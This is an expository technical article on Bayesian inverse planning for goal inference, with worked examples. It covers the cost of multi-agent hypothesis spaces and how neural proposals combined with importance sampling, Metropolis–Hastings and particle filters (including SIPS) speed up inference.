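# Neural proposals inside explicit inverse planning for fast multi-agent goal inference

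## What is inverse planning, and why is it slow with several agents?

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals from its actions. A planner starts with a goal and finds sensible actions. An observer doing inverse planning works in the other direction, looking for the goal that would have led a roughly rational planner to act as the agent did. Cognitive scientists developed the idea to explain how people read each other's intentions, and AI researchers use it in systems meant to notice what a person is trying to do and help. It works well when one agent moves about a small world with a few possible destinations. It gets slow when there are many possible goals, and much slower when several agents interact and reason about one another. Hybrid systems try to reduce the computation by using a learned component, often a neural network, to guess a few promising goals, which an explicit planning model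 then scores.

### One agent, two destinations

A woman is walking up a corridor that ends in a T-junction, with a café four steps to the left and a library four steps to the right. Each possible explanation of her walk ("she wants the café", "she wants the library") is a hypothesis. An observer who knows nothing about her habits gives each hypothesis a prior, the probability assigned before seeing any actions, of 0.5.

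A goal is a state the agent is trying to bring about, here being at the café or the library. A reward function scores states and actions by how much the agent wants them. In this example the goal determines the whole reward function, because every step has a reward of −1 until she arrives and 0 afterwards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used almost the same form for agents in mazes, with a reward of −√2 for diagonal steps and −1 for standing still. Most later work does something similar, so "goal" often means a complete reward function of fixed form.

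The observer also needs to know how likely each action is if a given goal is the true one. The usual choice is the Boltzmann action model, also called softmax:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is the lowest cost of any route to goal g that starts from state s with action a, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. At β = 0 she moves at random, and when β is large she almost always takes a lowest-cost route.

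Set β = 1 and watch her at the junction, where she can go left, right or back. If she wants the café, going left costs 4 steps in all. Going right or back costs 6, since she must undo the wasted step. The formula gives 0.787 for left and 0.107 for each of the others. If she wants the library, left is one of the wasteful moves and has probability 0.107. These probabilities of the observed action under each hypothesis are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1:

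P(café | left) = (0.5 × 0.787) / (0.5 × 0.787 + 0.5 × 0.107) ≈ 0.88

That number is the posterior, the belief after seeing the action. A second step to the left raises it to 0.98. Her walk up the corridor did not change the belief, because those steps were equally good for both destinations.

The answer depends on the observer's assumptions. After the first step left, the probability of the café is 0.73 with β = 0.5 and 0.98 with β = 2. If the observer knows that she visits the library nine days in ten, the probability of the café is 0.45 after the first step and 0.86 after the second. The inference is exact in every case, meaning that the calculation covers every hypothesis in the space without sampling.

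People seem to do something close to this. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of an agent moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the agent walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely, well before the agent turned towards any goal. The inverse planning model made the same inference, also because an agent with that goal would have taken the shortcut.

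The best version of the model correlated with people's judgments at 0.97, but a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards, reached 0.96 because most of the paths didn't distinguish the two. Their predictions differed where the latest step was ambiguous but the whole path was not. In those cases, people who had seen the agent go around the wall rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the crude rule made them about equally likely. The gap was much larger in a later experiment that asked people to predict the agent's route from a new starting point, where the best planning model reached 0.96 and an extension of the crude rule reached 0.54.

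The same experiments show that the results depend heavily on the choice of hypotheses. A model in which the agent had one fixed goal reached only 0.82 in the first experiment, and its best-fitting β was 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as noise. A model that let the agent change its goal midway fitted best at β = 2.0. In the route-prediction experiment, a third model, in which agents have subgoals along the way, did best. So a low β may mean that the agent is careless, or that the observer's hypotheses leave out one of the agent's goals.

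### The price of scoring every goal

The café calculation is small because the corridor is tiny, but it still needed Q for both destinations, so the observer had to plan a route to each first. Baker and colleagues noted that inverse planning is significantly harder than forward planning, since the observer has to search and evaluate a potentially very large space of explanations. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) explained in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that if inference requires the optimal solution for each goal, the observer must compute a plan, or a policy (a rule that gives an action for every state), for all the goals in advance. This is infeasible for all but the simplest problems.

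One remedy is to assume that the watched agent doesn't plan perfectly either. If she does only a limited amount of search before each move, the observer can simulate her with the same limited search. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give the cost of exact inference under this assumption as

O(G · B · T)

where G is the number of possible goals, B the planning budget (say, the maximum number of search iterations per step) and T the number of observed time steps. The cost is linear in each factor, which sounds harmless.

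Exact inference is slow when G, the number of possible goals, is large. The experiments used a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and the observer must guess the word before it is finished. Depending on the scenario, the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. With a budget of 100 search iterations per goal, exact inference over 807 words takes up to 80,700 iterations for each observed move, compared with 200 for the café and the library. G can also grow exponentially with the number of blocks. These scenarios used only nine to eleven blocks, and adding a few would greatly increase the number of possible words.

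### Why a second agent multiplies the work

If two people in the building ignore each other, the observer can score each person's possible goals separately, and the work only doubles. But once one person's actions depend on what the other wants, the observer has to score combinations of goals. For example, someone who steps aside at a doorway may be waiting for a friend or avoiding a rival, depending on where the other person is heading. The number of combinations is the product of the number of possible goals for each agent. With ten possible goals per agent, it grows as follows.

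| Situation | Hypotheses to score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 10 |
| Two agents who ignore each other | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Two agents who respond to each other's goals | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| The same pair, who may be friends, rivals or indifferent | 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 |
| Three agents, with one of those relationships for each pair | 10³ × 3³ = 27,000 |

Each of the 300 hypotheses in the fourth row requires a plan for both agents. With a budget of 100 search iterations per plan, each observed step can take up to 60,000 iterations, compared with 1,000 for a single agent with ten goals.

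Planning itself also gets harder. In a room of 100 squares, one agent can be in 100 places, but two agents who can't share a square can be in 9,900 arrangements. If each has five moves, the pair has 25 joint moves at every step. A budget B that was enough for one agent covers a much smaller fraction of this larger space, so the observer must either raise B or accept worse plans, which make the likelihoods less accurate.

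Nested reasoning, in which one agent reasons about how another reasons, also adds computation. To get out of a friend's way, an agent must predict what the friend will do, so a model of the agent has to contain a planner for the friend. If the agent doesn't know where the friend is going, it has to consider all ten possibilities, so planning one move for one agent requires about ten plans for the other. If the friend is making the same kind of guess in return, that becomes about a hundred. The level is the number of these nested steps. An observer who computed two levels from scratch for the 300 hypotheses would run around 60,000 plans at each time step, each with its own search budget. Formal nested models can store and reuse many of these results, so the actual computation is usually smaller, but it still grows with every level.

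In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no limit on the number of agents or levels of reasoning in the social situations people can think about. No single probabilistic model with a fixed set of variables covers them all.

### An early case: helping or hindering

Early researchers kept the problem manageable by using a very small hypothesis space. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) asked how an observer can tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another without knowing in advance what either agent wants.

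Their maze held a flower, a tree and two agents, Small and Large. Small wanted the flower or the tree. Large could want either of those, or could want to help Small, or to hinder it. That makes two goals for one agent and four for the other, eight combinations in all. The useful step was to define helping as a reward function that contains someone else's reward function:

reward to Large = ρ × (expected reward to Small) − (cost of Large's own action)

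A positive ρ makes Large a helper and a negative ρ makes it a hinderer. The size of ρ sets how much Large cares about Small compared with its own effort. Any action, such as pushing, moving a boulder or stepping aside, counts as help when it raises Small's expected reward, so one definition covers behaviour that looks quite different on screen.

To work out what Large would do, the model first plans for Small under each goal Small might have, then plans for Large given those predictions. The observer applies Bayes' rule with β = 2 and sums over Small's possible goals to get a posterior over Large's goals. Ullman and colleagues stopped the nesting at the first level, so Small didn't model Large's goals and treated Large as moving at random, with a preference for low-effort actions. Even here the true count was well above eight, because the model also averaged over several strengths and shapes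 of reward (for instance, whether the flower is rewarding only up close or from across the room).

Twenty adults judged 96 clips. Inverse planning correlated with their judgments of Large's goal at 0.83. A model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, reached 0.77 after being fitted to the participants' answers. The cue model did slightly better than inverse planning on plain object goals but much worse on helping (0.67 against 0.86) and hindering (0.66 against 0.81), which it often failed to distinguish. It also generalized poorly, with its correlation falling to 0.42 when it was fitted to scenes without a boulder and tested on scenes with one.

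The planning model also made mistakes. In one scene, Small is about to reach the flower when Large gives it a last push. People judged that Large was helping, but the model didn't, because Small was nearly there anyway and a reward-maximising helper would have saved its energy. An explicit reward function lets researchers see why the model went wrong, and the paper proposes a specific change to the helper's reward. But these scenes all took place in one small maze with eight goal combinations, and the same method would need much more computation with hundreds of goals per agent.

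### A network that skips the planner

The alternative is to drop the planner and learn to predict behaviour directly. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) does this with a neural network called ToMnet, named after "theory of mind", the ability to represent other people's mental states. ToMnet is trained on the behaviour of many different agents in small grid worlds. For each agent, it receives some past episodes and learns to predict what the agent will do in a new maze. The character net compresses the past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent, and the mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. The prediction net uses both to output probabilities for the agent's next move, which object it will end up taking, and where it will spend its time.

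ToMnet never searches for a route. It uses amortized inference, which means the network is trained once and each later inference is a quick pass through it. The computation in that pass doesn't grow with the number of goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted an observer that could keep up with an agent as it acts. On simple agents with random habits, where the exact Bayesian answer is known, the network learned to approximate it. It also learned that agents act on what they have seen. If an object moved while the agent wasn't looking, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go back to the object's old location.

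Besides being faster, learning doesn't require anyone to write down how the observed agents think. Among agents that were themselves trained neural networks, ToMnet distinguished two kinds that the researchers hadn't known about. Some explored by following walls to the right and others by following them to the left, a difference that a Boltzmann planner would have had to treat as noise.

ToMnet has no explicit goal from which its other predictions follow. It forecasts which object an agent will take, which is close to a goal, but this is only one of several outputs, so nobody can change the goal to "library" and have the network work out a new route. The agents' preferences were sometimes easy to read from the character net's numbers. With two numbers per agent, agents that liked the same object had similar numbers. Harder agents required longer lists, whose structure was difficult to make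 out until a training penalty limited how much information the numbers could carry. The network also learned the habits of the agents it trained on, and its predictions were worse for agents of a different type. Each of its worlds had only one agent, and the paper describes the extension to several as simple but doesn't try it.

A planner gives a posterior over goals that a person can read and argue with, but the computation multiplies with each agent and each level of reasoning. A network predicts quickly but leaves the goal implicit. A hybrid uses the network only to suggest candidates. It might propose ten of the 300 hypotheses, have the planner score those ten, and use importance weights to correct for the way the network chose them. The question is whether a hybrid can use little more computation than the network and still reach the posterior the planner would get by scoring every hypothesis.

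## How can a network's guesses speed up inference without fixing the answer?

A network trained on examples of behaviour learns which goals were common in them. If most people in the training data were heading for the café, the network will propose the café too often, and an estimate based on counting its proposals would be biased in the same way. A hybrid corrects for this with importance weights. As the number of proposals grows, the effect of the network's bias disappears, and the result depends only on the prior and the planner's likelihoods.

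### The importance weight

Call the observed actions a. By Bayes' rule, the posterior P(g | a) of a goal g is P(g) · P(a | g) divided by P(a), the sum of those products over all goals. Importance sampling replaces the sum with a sample, so the observer doesn't have to plan for every goal. The network takes the actions as input and outputs a proposal q(g | a), which is a probability for each goal. The observer draws N goals from q and gives each one an importance weight:

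w(g) = P(g) · P(a | g) / q(g | a)

The estimated posterior of a goal is the total weight of its draws divided by the total weight of all the draws.

To see why the division removes the network's bias, suppose N is very large. Goal g then makes up a fraction q(g | a) of the draws, and each of those draws has weight w(g). Its share of the weight, per draw, is

q(g | a) · w(g) = P(g) · P(a | g)

and q has cancelled. If the network proposes a goal ten times too often, the goal turns up ten times too often, but each appearance counts for a tenth as much. Summing over all goals gives P(a), so the ratio is the posterior. The textbook *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) gives the same identity for the average of any function, with the weight defined as the target distribution divided by the proposal. Nobody has to know P(a) in advance, because the observer divides by the total weight instead.

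The cancellation needs q(g | a) to be above zero for every goal that could have produced the actions. A goal the network can never propose gets a posterior of zero however well it explains the actions, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

### Four goals and a network that favours the wrong one

Suppose there are four possible goals, A to D, each with a prior of 0.25. The observed actions have probability 0.40 if the goal is A, 0.10 if it is B, 0.02 if it is C and 0.001 if it is D. The network favours B. Ten draws in proportion to its proposal probabilities give this:

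| Goal | Likelihood | Proposal probability | Weight of one draw | Draws | Total weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.042 | 6 | 0.250 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

The last column gives the exact answer, which the observer could also get by dividing each likelihood by the sum of all four. The network proposed B three times as often as A, but A is still four times as probable as B in the result.

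The match is perfect only because the draws fell in exact proportion to the proposal probabilities. Real draws are random, so the posterior varies between runs. A run with one A among its ten draws gives A a posterior of about 0.60, a run with three gives about 0.85, and roughly one run in nine contains no A.

Small samples also bias the estimate towards the network's proposal. With a single draw, whichever goal comes up gets all the weight, so the average estimate for A over many runs is 0.20, the network's proposal probability. With ten draws the average is 0.67, and with a hundred it is 0.76, close to the true 0.77. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain that the bias arises because the estimate is a ratio of two random quantities. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of draws, but it can be far from negligible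 at low or intermediate N. This matters for hybrids because they are designed to keep N small.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a general error bound for estimates of the average of any quantity that stays between −1 and 1. With N draws, the bias and the mean squared error are each at most 4ρ/N, where ρ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight, with both averages taken over the proposal. ρ is 1 when the proposal equals the posterior and about 3.0 in the four-goal example, so 1,000 draws guarantee a mean squared error below 0.012. The actual mean squared error for A's posterior would be about 0.0002, so the bound is loose, but it holds for every such quantity.

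Sampling is useful when there are hundreds of goals and only a handful explain the actions. With only four goals, it is unnecessary, since scoring all of them takes four rounds of planning.

### What a poor proposal costs

The usual measure of a weighted sample is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size estimates how many draws taken directly from the posterior would be as accurate as the N weighted ones. It ranges from 1, when a single draw has all the weight, to N, when the weights are equal. For the ten draws above it is about 3.3, because the two As have most of the weight. A network that gave all four goals equal probability would get about 4.0, so this network is slightly less efficient than guessing uniformly, though it still leads to the right posterior.

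Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that the effective sample size is roughly N/ρ, and ρ can grow quickly with several agents. Suppose each agent has four possible goals and the network makes the same mistake about each one, independently. If ρ is 3.0 for one agent, it is about 9 for two and 28 for three. Keeping the effective sample size at 3.3 would then take about 30 draws for two agents and 91 for three. Exact inference is simpler in both cases because there are only 16 and 64 combinations to score. In the extreme case, called weight collapse, one draw gets nearly all the weight unless N grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. A network for several agents must therefore be much better than the one in the example, and it helps if it can propose combinations of goals that fit together.

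Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a less pessimistic figure. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ q) = Σ P(g | a) · log [P(g | a) / q(g | a)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under a condition that often holds in large problems, the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL). In one of their examples, the target distribution is 100 flips of a biased coin and the proposal is 100 flips of a fair one. If the biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, their formula gives a few thousand samples, with a wide margin either way, while a calculation based on variance gives about 2.8 million. The variance is high because of rare draws with enormous weights, but most runs are accurate without them. Both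 figures grow exponentially with the number of flips, so even by the lower estimate, a bad proposal needs too many samples in a large problem.

An observer usually can't compute ρ or the KL divergence because both depend on the unknown posterior, so in practice people monitor the effective sample size. Elvira and colleagues argue that it is a poor guide. Its formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for which goals the draws landed on or what the observer wants to know. In the four-goal example, it errs in both directions.

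- For the question "how probable is A?", a large-sample calculation makes the ten draws worth about nine direct draws from the posterior, far more than 3.3. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes that the weight of a draw is unrelated to how far that draw's value lies from the average. Here the two are closely related, because the heavy draws are all As and A already has most of the probability.
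- A run that happens to draw eight Bs, one C and one D has an effective sample size of 9.1, nearly the maximum, and gives A nothing.

The second error is the dangerous one. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check: compute the largest weight's share of the total, average it over repeated runs, and trust the estimate only when that average is tiny, say below 0.01. (In the table above, the share is 0.38.) They also construct a case where this check fails. The proposal is uniform over a huge number of options, but the target puts half its probability on one of them. Until a draw hits that option, all the weights are equal and the estimate looks reliable. A check that uses only the draws probably can't detect a goal that none of them hit.

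### Training the network on simulated agents

Researchers can also use the KL divergence to train the network. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) starts from a probabilistic program, whose random choices define a model of how the data arise. For goal inference, the program would pick a goal from the prior, run the planner and choose actions with the Boltzmann rule. Inference compilation uses such a program to train a neural network that proposes values for the hidden choices.

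The aim is to make KL(P ‖ q) small for any actions the observer might see. The divergence splits into two sums:

KL(P ‖ q) = Σ P(g | a) · log P(g | a) − Σ P(g | a) · log q(g | a)

The first sum doesn't involve the network, so training can ignore it. The second is an average over goals drawn from the posterior, which looks like a problem, since the posterior is the thing nobody can compute cheaply. But the training averages over action sequences as well, each in proportion to its probability P(a), and P(a) · P(g | a) is just P(g, a), the joint probability of the goal and the actions. Sampling from the joint distribution is easy. The program picks a goal, simulates an agent pursuing it, and records the pair. The training loss is then

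average of −log q(g | a) over simulated pairs (g, a)

Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood training, which raises the probability the network gives to each simulated agent's actual goal. Training needs no examples of correct posteriors, but a flexible enough network minimises the loss by outputting the correct posterior.

The program can generate unlimited labelled examples, and Le and colleagues discard each batch after using it once, so the network can't overfit to a fixed dataset. During training, the planner only has to run forwards, once per simulated agent and for one goal at a time. As in any amortized inference, the heavy computation happens up front.

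Le and colleagues tested the method on Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to block bots. They wrote a program to generate each of seven styles and trained a network on about 16 million simulated images. The system recognised 91.0% to 99.9% of new images from the same programs, depending on the style, and took less than a tenth of a second per image. An earlier method that started inference from scratch for each image took minutes in their implementation.

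The system at first recognised fewer than 10% of the real Captchas that Le and colleagues collected, 500 from Wikipedia and 500 from Facebook. After several rounds of adjusting the model's assumptions about font size and visual noise, it reached 81% on Wikipedia and 42% on Facebook. Importance weights couldn't have fixed the early failures, because they correct the network towards the model, and the model was wrong about the images. They conclude that an overly broad model is better than a narrow, wrong one. For goal inference, that suggests training on simulated agents with a range of rationality parameters and habits, so that an unusually careless walker isn't completely unfamiliar to the network.

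The direction of the divergence also matters, because KL(P ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ P) penalise different mistakes. Suppose that, given the actions, two of ten goals are equally likely and the other eight are impossible. A broad network gives each of the two likely goals a probability of 0.25 and spreads the remaining half over the impossible ones. A narrow network puts all its probability on one of the two likely goals.

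| Proposal | KL(P ‖ q), used in training | KL(q ‖ P), the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: covers both likely goals, wastes half its draws | 0.69 | infinite |
| Narrow: covers only one of them | infinite | 0.69 |

The training loss allows the broad network and rules out the narrow one, which is what importance sampling needs. Half the draws from the broad network are impossible goals and get a weight of zero, so the observer needs about twice as many draws. The narrow network makes the observer certain of one goal when two are equally likely, and because all the weights are equal, they don't reveal the error. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* likewise recommends that, for continuous distributions, a proposal have heavier tails than its target.

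### Accepting or rejecting one guess at a time

The network's proposals can also drive a method that needs no weighted sample. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm keeps one current goal g. At each step it draws a candidate g′ from a proposal q(g′ | g), which may depend on the current goal, and moves to the candidate with probability

min{1, [P(g′) · P(a | g′) · q(g | g′)] / [P(g) · P(a | g) · q(g′ | g)]}

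If the sampler doesn't move, it counts the current goal again. Over a long run, the fraction of steps it spends at each goal approaches the posterior. *Score-based Metropolis-Hastings for Fractional Langevin Algorithms* (2026) gives this standard form and notes that the target is needed only up to a constant, so P(a) is again unnecessary. The q terms correct for the proposal, as the division does in the importance weight. Without them, the rule is correct only for symmetric proposals, in which a jump from g to g′ is as likely to be proposed as the jump back. The original Metropolis algorithm assumed this symmetry, and *Efficient Irreversible Monte Carlo samplers* (2019) recounts that Hastings later showed the assumption wasn't needed.

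When the network's proposals depend on the observed actions but not on the current goal, the fraction in the rule is w(g′)/w(g), the ratio of the two importance weights. In the four-goal example, a chain at B that draws A always moves, since A's weight is larger. A chain at A that draws B moves with probability 0.042/0.5, about 0.08, so the chain usually stays at A even though the network proposes B most of the time. In the long run, moves between A and B balance exactly, with the chain going from A to B in 0.77 × 0.6 × 0.083 ≈ 0.038 of its steps and from B to A in 0.19 × 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.038. This property, called detailed balance, keeps the chain's distribution at the posterior once it has reached it.

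Each step of the chain depends on the last, so the chain can't score its guesses in parallel as importance sampling can. But it can change a hypothesis a little at a time, for example by replacing one agent's goal and keeping the other's, so it doesn't need a proposal that gets everything right at once.

Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, used Metropolis–Hastings with a planner whose likelihood they couldn't calculate. The planner finds a route by growing a random tree of possible paths. This takes thousands of random choices, and calculating the probability of a particular route would require summing over all the combinations of choices that could produce it. One of their two solutions is to propose a new goal and rerun the planner to get a new route. The unknown probability of each route then appears once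 in the model and once in the proposal, so it cancels. The algorithm's decision to accept the new goal and route depends on the prior, the goal proposal and how well the new route fits the observed positions.

This can waste a lot of planning on routes that the rule then rejects. The second solution uses a neural network to guess the planner's internal choices from the goal and the route. Dividing the joint probability of the choices and the route by the probability the network gave to its guess, and averaging over several guesses, gives an unbiased estimate of the missing likelihood. This is importance sampling again, now over the planner's choices, so the network must again be able to propose every set of choices that could have led to the route.

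### Updating the guesses as the agent moves

An agent that is still walking gives the observer a new action every moment. A particle filter keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, called particles, and updates them instead of starting again. When a new action arrives, each weight changes by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight × P(latest action | state, g)

Suppose the next action in the four-goal example has probability 0.05 under A, 0.60 under B and 0.30 under both C and D. The total weights of A, B, C and D change from 1.0, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.0025 to 0.05, 0.15, 0.015 and 0.00075. B's posterior rises from 0.19 to 0.70 without any new proposals.

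After many steps, a few particles usually have nearly all the weight, and the planner spends its time on goals that hardly matter. Particle filters deal with this by resampling: they draw a new set of N particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, then make the weights equal. Goals with low weights tend to disappear, and goals with high weights get copied. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) describes particle filtering as a combination of step-by-step importance sampling and resampling.

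When the hidden quantity is a fixed goal, resampling can copy goals but never add one. An observer who had resampled ten particles before the surprising action would have lost C in about 68% of runs and D in about 98%. No later action could restore a lost goal, even an action that only D could explain. The effective sample size wouldn't show the loss. As Elvira and colleagues point out, it always equals N straight after resampling, even if all N particles are copies of one goal.

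Zhi-Xuan and colleagues solve this in the word-stacking game by proposing new goals at every step. After each observed move, their algorithm does the following:

1. It draws N new goals from a proposal that depends on the current state and the latest action.
2. It simulates the planner for each new goal from the beginning, and computes the importance weight, which is the joint probability of the goal, the plans and everything observed so far, divided by the proposal probability.
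3. It multiplies the weight of each older goal by the likelihood of the latest action.
4. It resamples the combined set down to N.
5. It merges identical goals and adds up their weights.

Their proposal uses statistics about which letters tend to go together instead of a neural network, but the weights work the same way. In their illustration, someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", and the proposal suggests "pink". The person then puts a "t" on the "p". The letter statistics still favour "pink", since "p" is a likely way to complete "ink". But under the planner, someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the "p", so the weight of "pink" falls and resampling removes it.

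Step 2 takes the most computation. Each new goal must be evaluated against the whole history, so in principle the work grows with the square of the number of observed steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that reusing earlier likelihood calculations makes this growth close to linear in practice, and that a slight variant, which drops old observations, guarantees this.

Another option is to drop the particle filter and repeat importance sampling from scratch after every action. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) used networks to propose goals for agents that reason about each other. They found that repeating importance sampling worked better than sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes particle filters. The networks' proposals improved sharply as they received more of the agents' behaviour, and a particle filter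 would have kept relying on goals proposed after only a few steps.

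## What can be proposed when one agent is watched?

Importance weights can correct a guess about any hidden quantity, so designers of a hybrid must choose what its learned component guesses. For a single agent, researchers have guessed either the random choices the agent's planner made on the way to a given goal, or the goal itself. The first approach reduces the computation needed to score each goal, and the second reduces the number of goals to score. In the work described here, researchers used a neural network only to guess the planner's choices.

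### Guessing what happened inside the planner

The Boltzmann model in the café example needs the cost of the best route from every position the agent might reach. This is awkward for a drone crossing an open area, which has infinitely many positions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues instead used a path planner from robotics and assumed that the agent takes whatever route the planner returns.

The planner works on a square map with obstacles. It starts a tree at the agent's position and repeatedly picks a random point on the map, finds the nearest point in the tree, and grows a branch part of the way towards the random point if no obstacle blocks it. Once the tree is big enough and a new point has a clear line of sight to the goal, the branches leading back to the start form a route. The planner then cuts out unnecessary corners and randomly shifts the remaining points, keeping the shifts that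 shorten the route. It can repeat the whole procedure several times and keep the shortest route.

The model represents a careless agent as one that stops planning early, so the numbers of attempts and nudging rounds play roughly the same role as β in the Boltzmann model. With one attempt and no nudging, 60 runs to the same goal produced widely scattered routes, whereas with ten attempts and 1,000 rounds, nearly all the routes were close to the shortest one.

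Nobody can compute the probability of a particular route under such a planner, and the previous section mentioned two ways around this. The simpler one, cascading resimulation, proposes a new goal g′, reruns the planner to get a new route z′, and accepts both with probability

min{1, [P(g′) · P(o | z′) · q(g | g′)] / [P(g) · P(o | z) · q(g′ | g)]}

where o stands for the observed positions and P(o | z) allows for measurement noise around the route z. The planner's own probabilities have cancelled. The word "cascading" refers to models in which one planner's output feeds into another. The algorithm then reruns the second planner as well, so that its unknown probability cancels too.

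Proposing a goal and rerunning the planner works when the planner is predictable, because a rerun for the right goal will usually look like the observed route. It works badly when the planner makes an important choice that the goal doesn't determine. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built such a case, in which the drone flies half the time through a waypoint chosen uniformly from the whole map. Suppose the map is one unit wide and a rerun fits the observations only if its waypoint lands within 0.05 of the real one. That happens in about one rerun in 250, so the algorithm will repeatedly reject the true goal.

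Nested inference, the second way, has a neural network guess the planner's hidden choices u from the goal and the observed route. With K guesses, the estimated likelihood is their average importance weight:

estimated P(z | g) = (1/K) · Σ P(u, z | g) / q(u | g, z)

Here z is the observed route and q is the probability that the network gave to its guess. Suppose the planner goes through waypoint A or B with equal probability, and the observed route has probability 0.02 if the planner goes through A and 0.18 if it goes through B. The true likelihood is then 0.10. Guessing a waypoint at random gives an estimate of 0.02 or 0.18, each half the time. A network that picks B 80% of the time gives 0.5 × 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.1125 when it picks B and 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.05 when it picks A. Both methods average exactly 0.10, but the network's estimates vary much less.

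The Metropolis–Hastings rule assumes exact probabilities, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show that the algorithm is still exact in the long run with a noisy estimate if it treats the guessed choices as part of the hypothesis. To do this, it stores the estimate for the current goal and reuses it until the chain moves, instead of drawing a fresh one at each step. A chance overestimate can therefore hold the chain at one goal for a while, and a bad network leads to many rejections. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not establish how quickly the chain converges for a network of a given quality.

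Training works as in inference compilation, except that the network learns to predict the planner's hidden choices instead of the goal. The planner therefore can't be a black box during training, because it needs added code to record its random numbers. In the waypoint model, the network guesses only whether there was a waypoint and where it was, and the ordinary planner fills in the rest.

### Drones, walkers and an imaginary wall

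The paper has three main examples, and only the waypoint example uses a neural network.

In the first, a drone flies past an enclosure, and the observer must infer its goal. When the enclosure has openings at the top and the bottom, the inferred goals lie outside it, because a drone heading inside would have used the bottom opening. When the bottom is closed, the same path makes a goal inside fairly probable. People made the same inference about the wall with a gap in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, but here the planner handles continuous space.

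The second example adds the waypoint. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 planner runs, all with the same map and starting point. With the network, the sampler reached a roughly correct distribution over goals in 100 to 300 milliseconds, while cascading resimulation took 10 to 30 seconds for similar accuracy. Both methods were applied to the same model, so the speedup comes from the network's guesses. Because the network was trained on one map, a drone in a different building would probably need a new one, and the 10,000 training runs must be completed before the first inference.

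In the third example, the researchers filmed two people walking around tables and asked whether they were heading for the same place. The model first decides whether the goal is shared, then plans a route for each person. After a short stretch of video, the probability of a shared goal was 0.63, and after a longer one it was 0.82. Judgments from 30 people moved in the same direction. In another video, the two walked to different places, and none of the samples had a shared goal. In the model, each person's route depends only on that person's own start and destination. Neither walker steps aside for the other or guesses where the other is going, so planning takes only twice as much computation as for one person. The sampler drew all its proposals from the prior.

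In an example in the appendix, the model infers a belief along with the goal. A wall divides a room, leaving a way around at the top and another at the bottom. The agent starts on the right and ends in the upper left corner, but takes the longer way around the bottom. The model infers that the agent believes something is blocking the top, although the obstacle's exact size and position remain uncertain. The hypothesis contains both the goal and the mistaken belief, and the same acceptance rule applies to them together.

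None of these experiments used learned proposals for the goals. The network in the waypoint example takes a candidate goal as input and helps to score it, so it does not reduce the number of candidates to score.

### Extending plans as actions arrive

In the drone model, the drone plans its complete route before it moves. In Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020, agents plan a little, act, and then plan again, which saves the observer a lot of computation.

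The modelled agent begins by drawing a search budget at random, which averages 38 states in most of the experiments. It then searches from its current state, choosing which state s to explore next with probability proportional to

exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

where f(s, g) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ sets how erratic the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the state that it explored last. It searches again when it gets there, or if something happens that its plan didn't cover.

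Each particle in SIPS is a goal together with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm runs one more limited search to extend each plan that has run out. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, allowing for some noise. Only a few plans need extending at a time, so the observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

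SIPS resamples when the effective sample size falls below a quarter of the number of particles. It can then use two kinds of Metropolis–Hastings move to bring back goals that resampling has dropped. One proposes a goal that seems close to where the agent is now. The other keeps the goal, finds roughly where the particle's predicted path diverged from the observed one, and replans from there. Both proposals are based on the data, but the researchers wrote them by hand.

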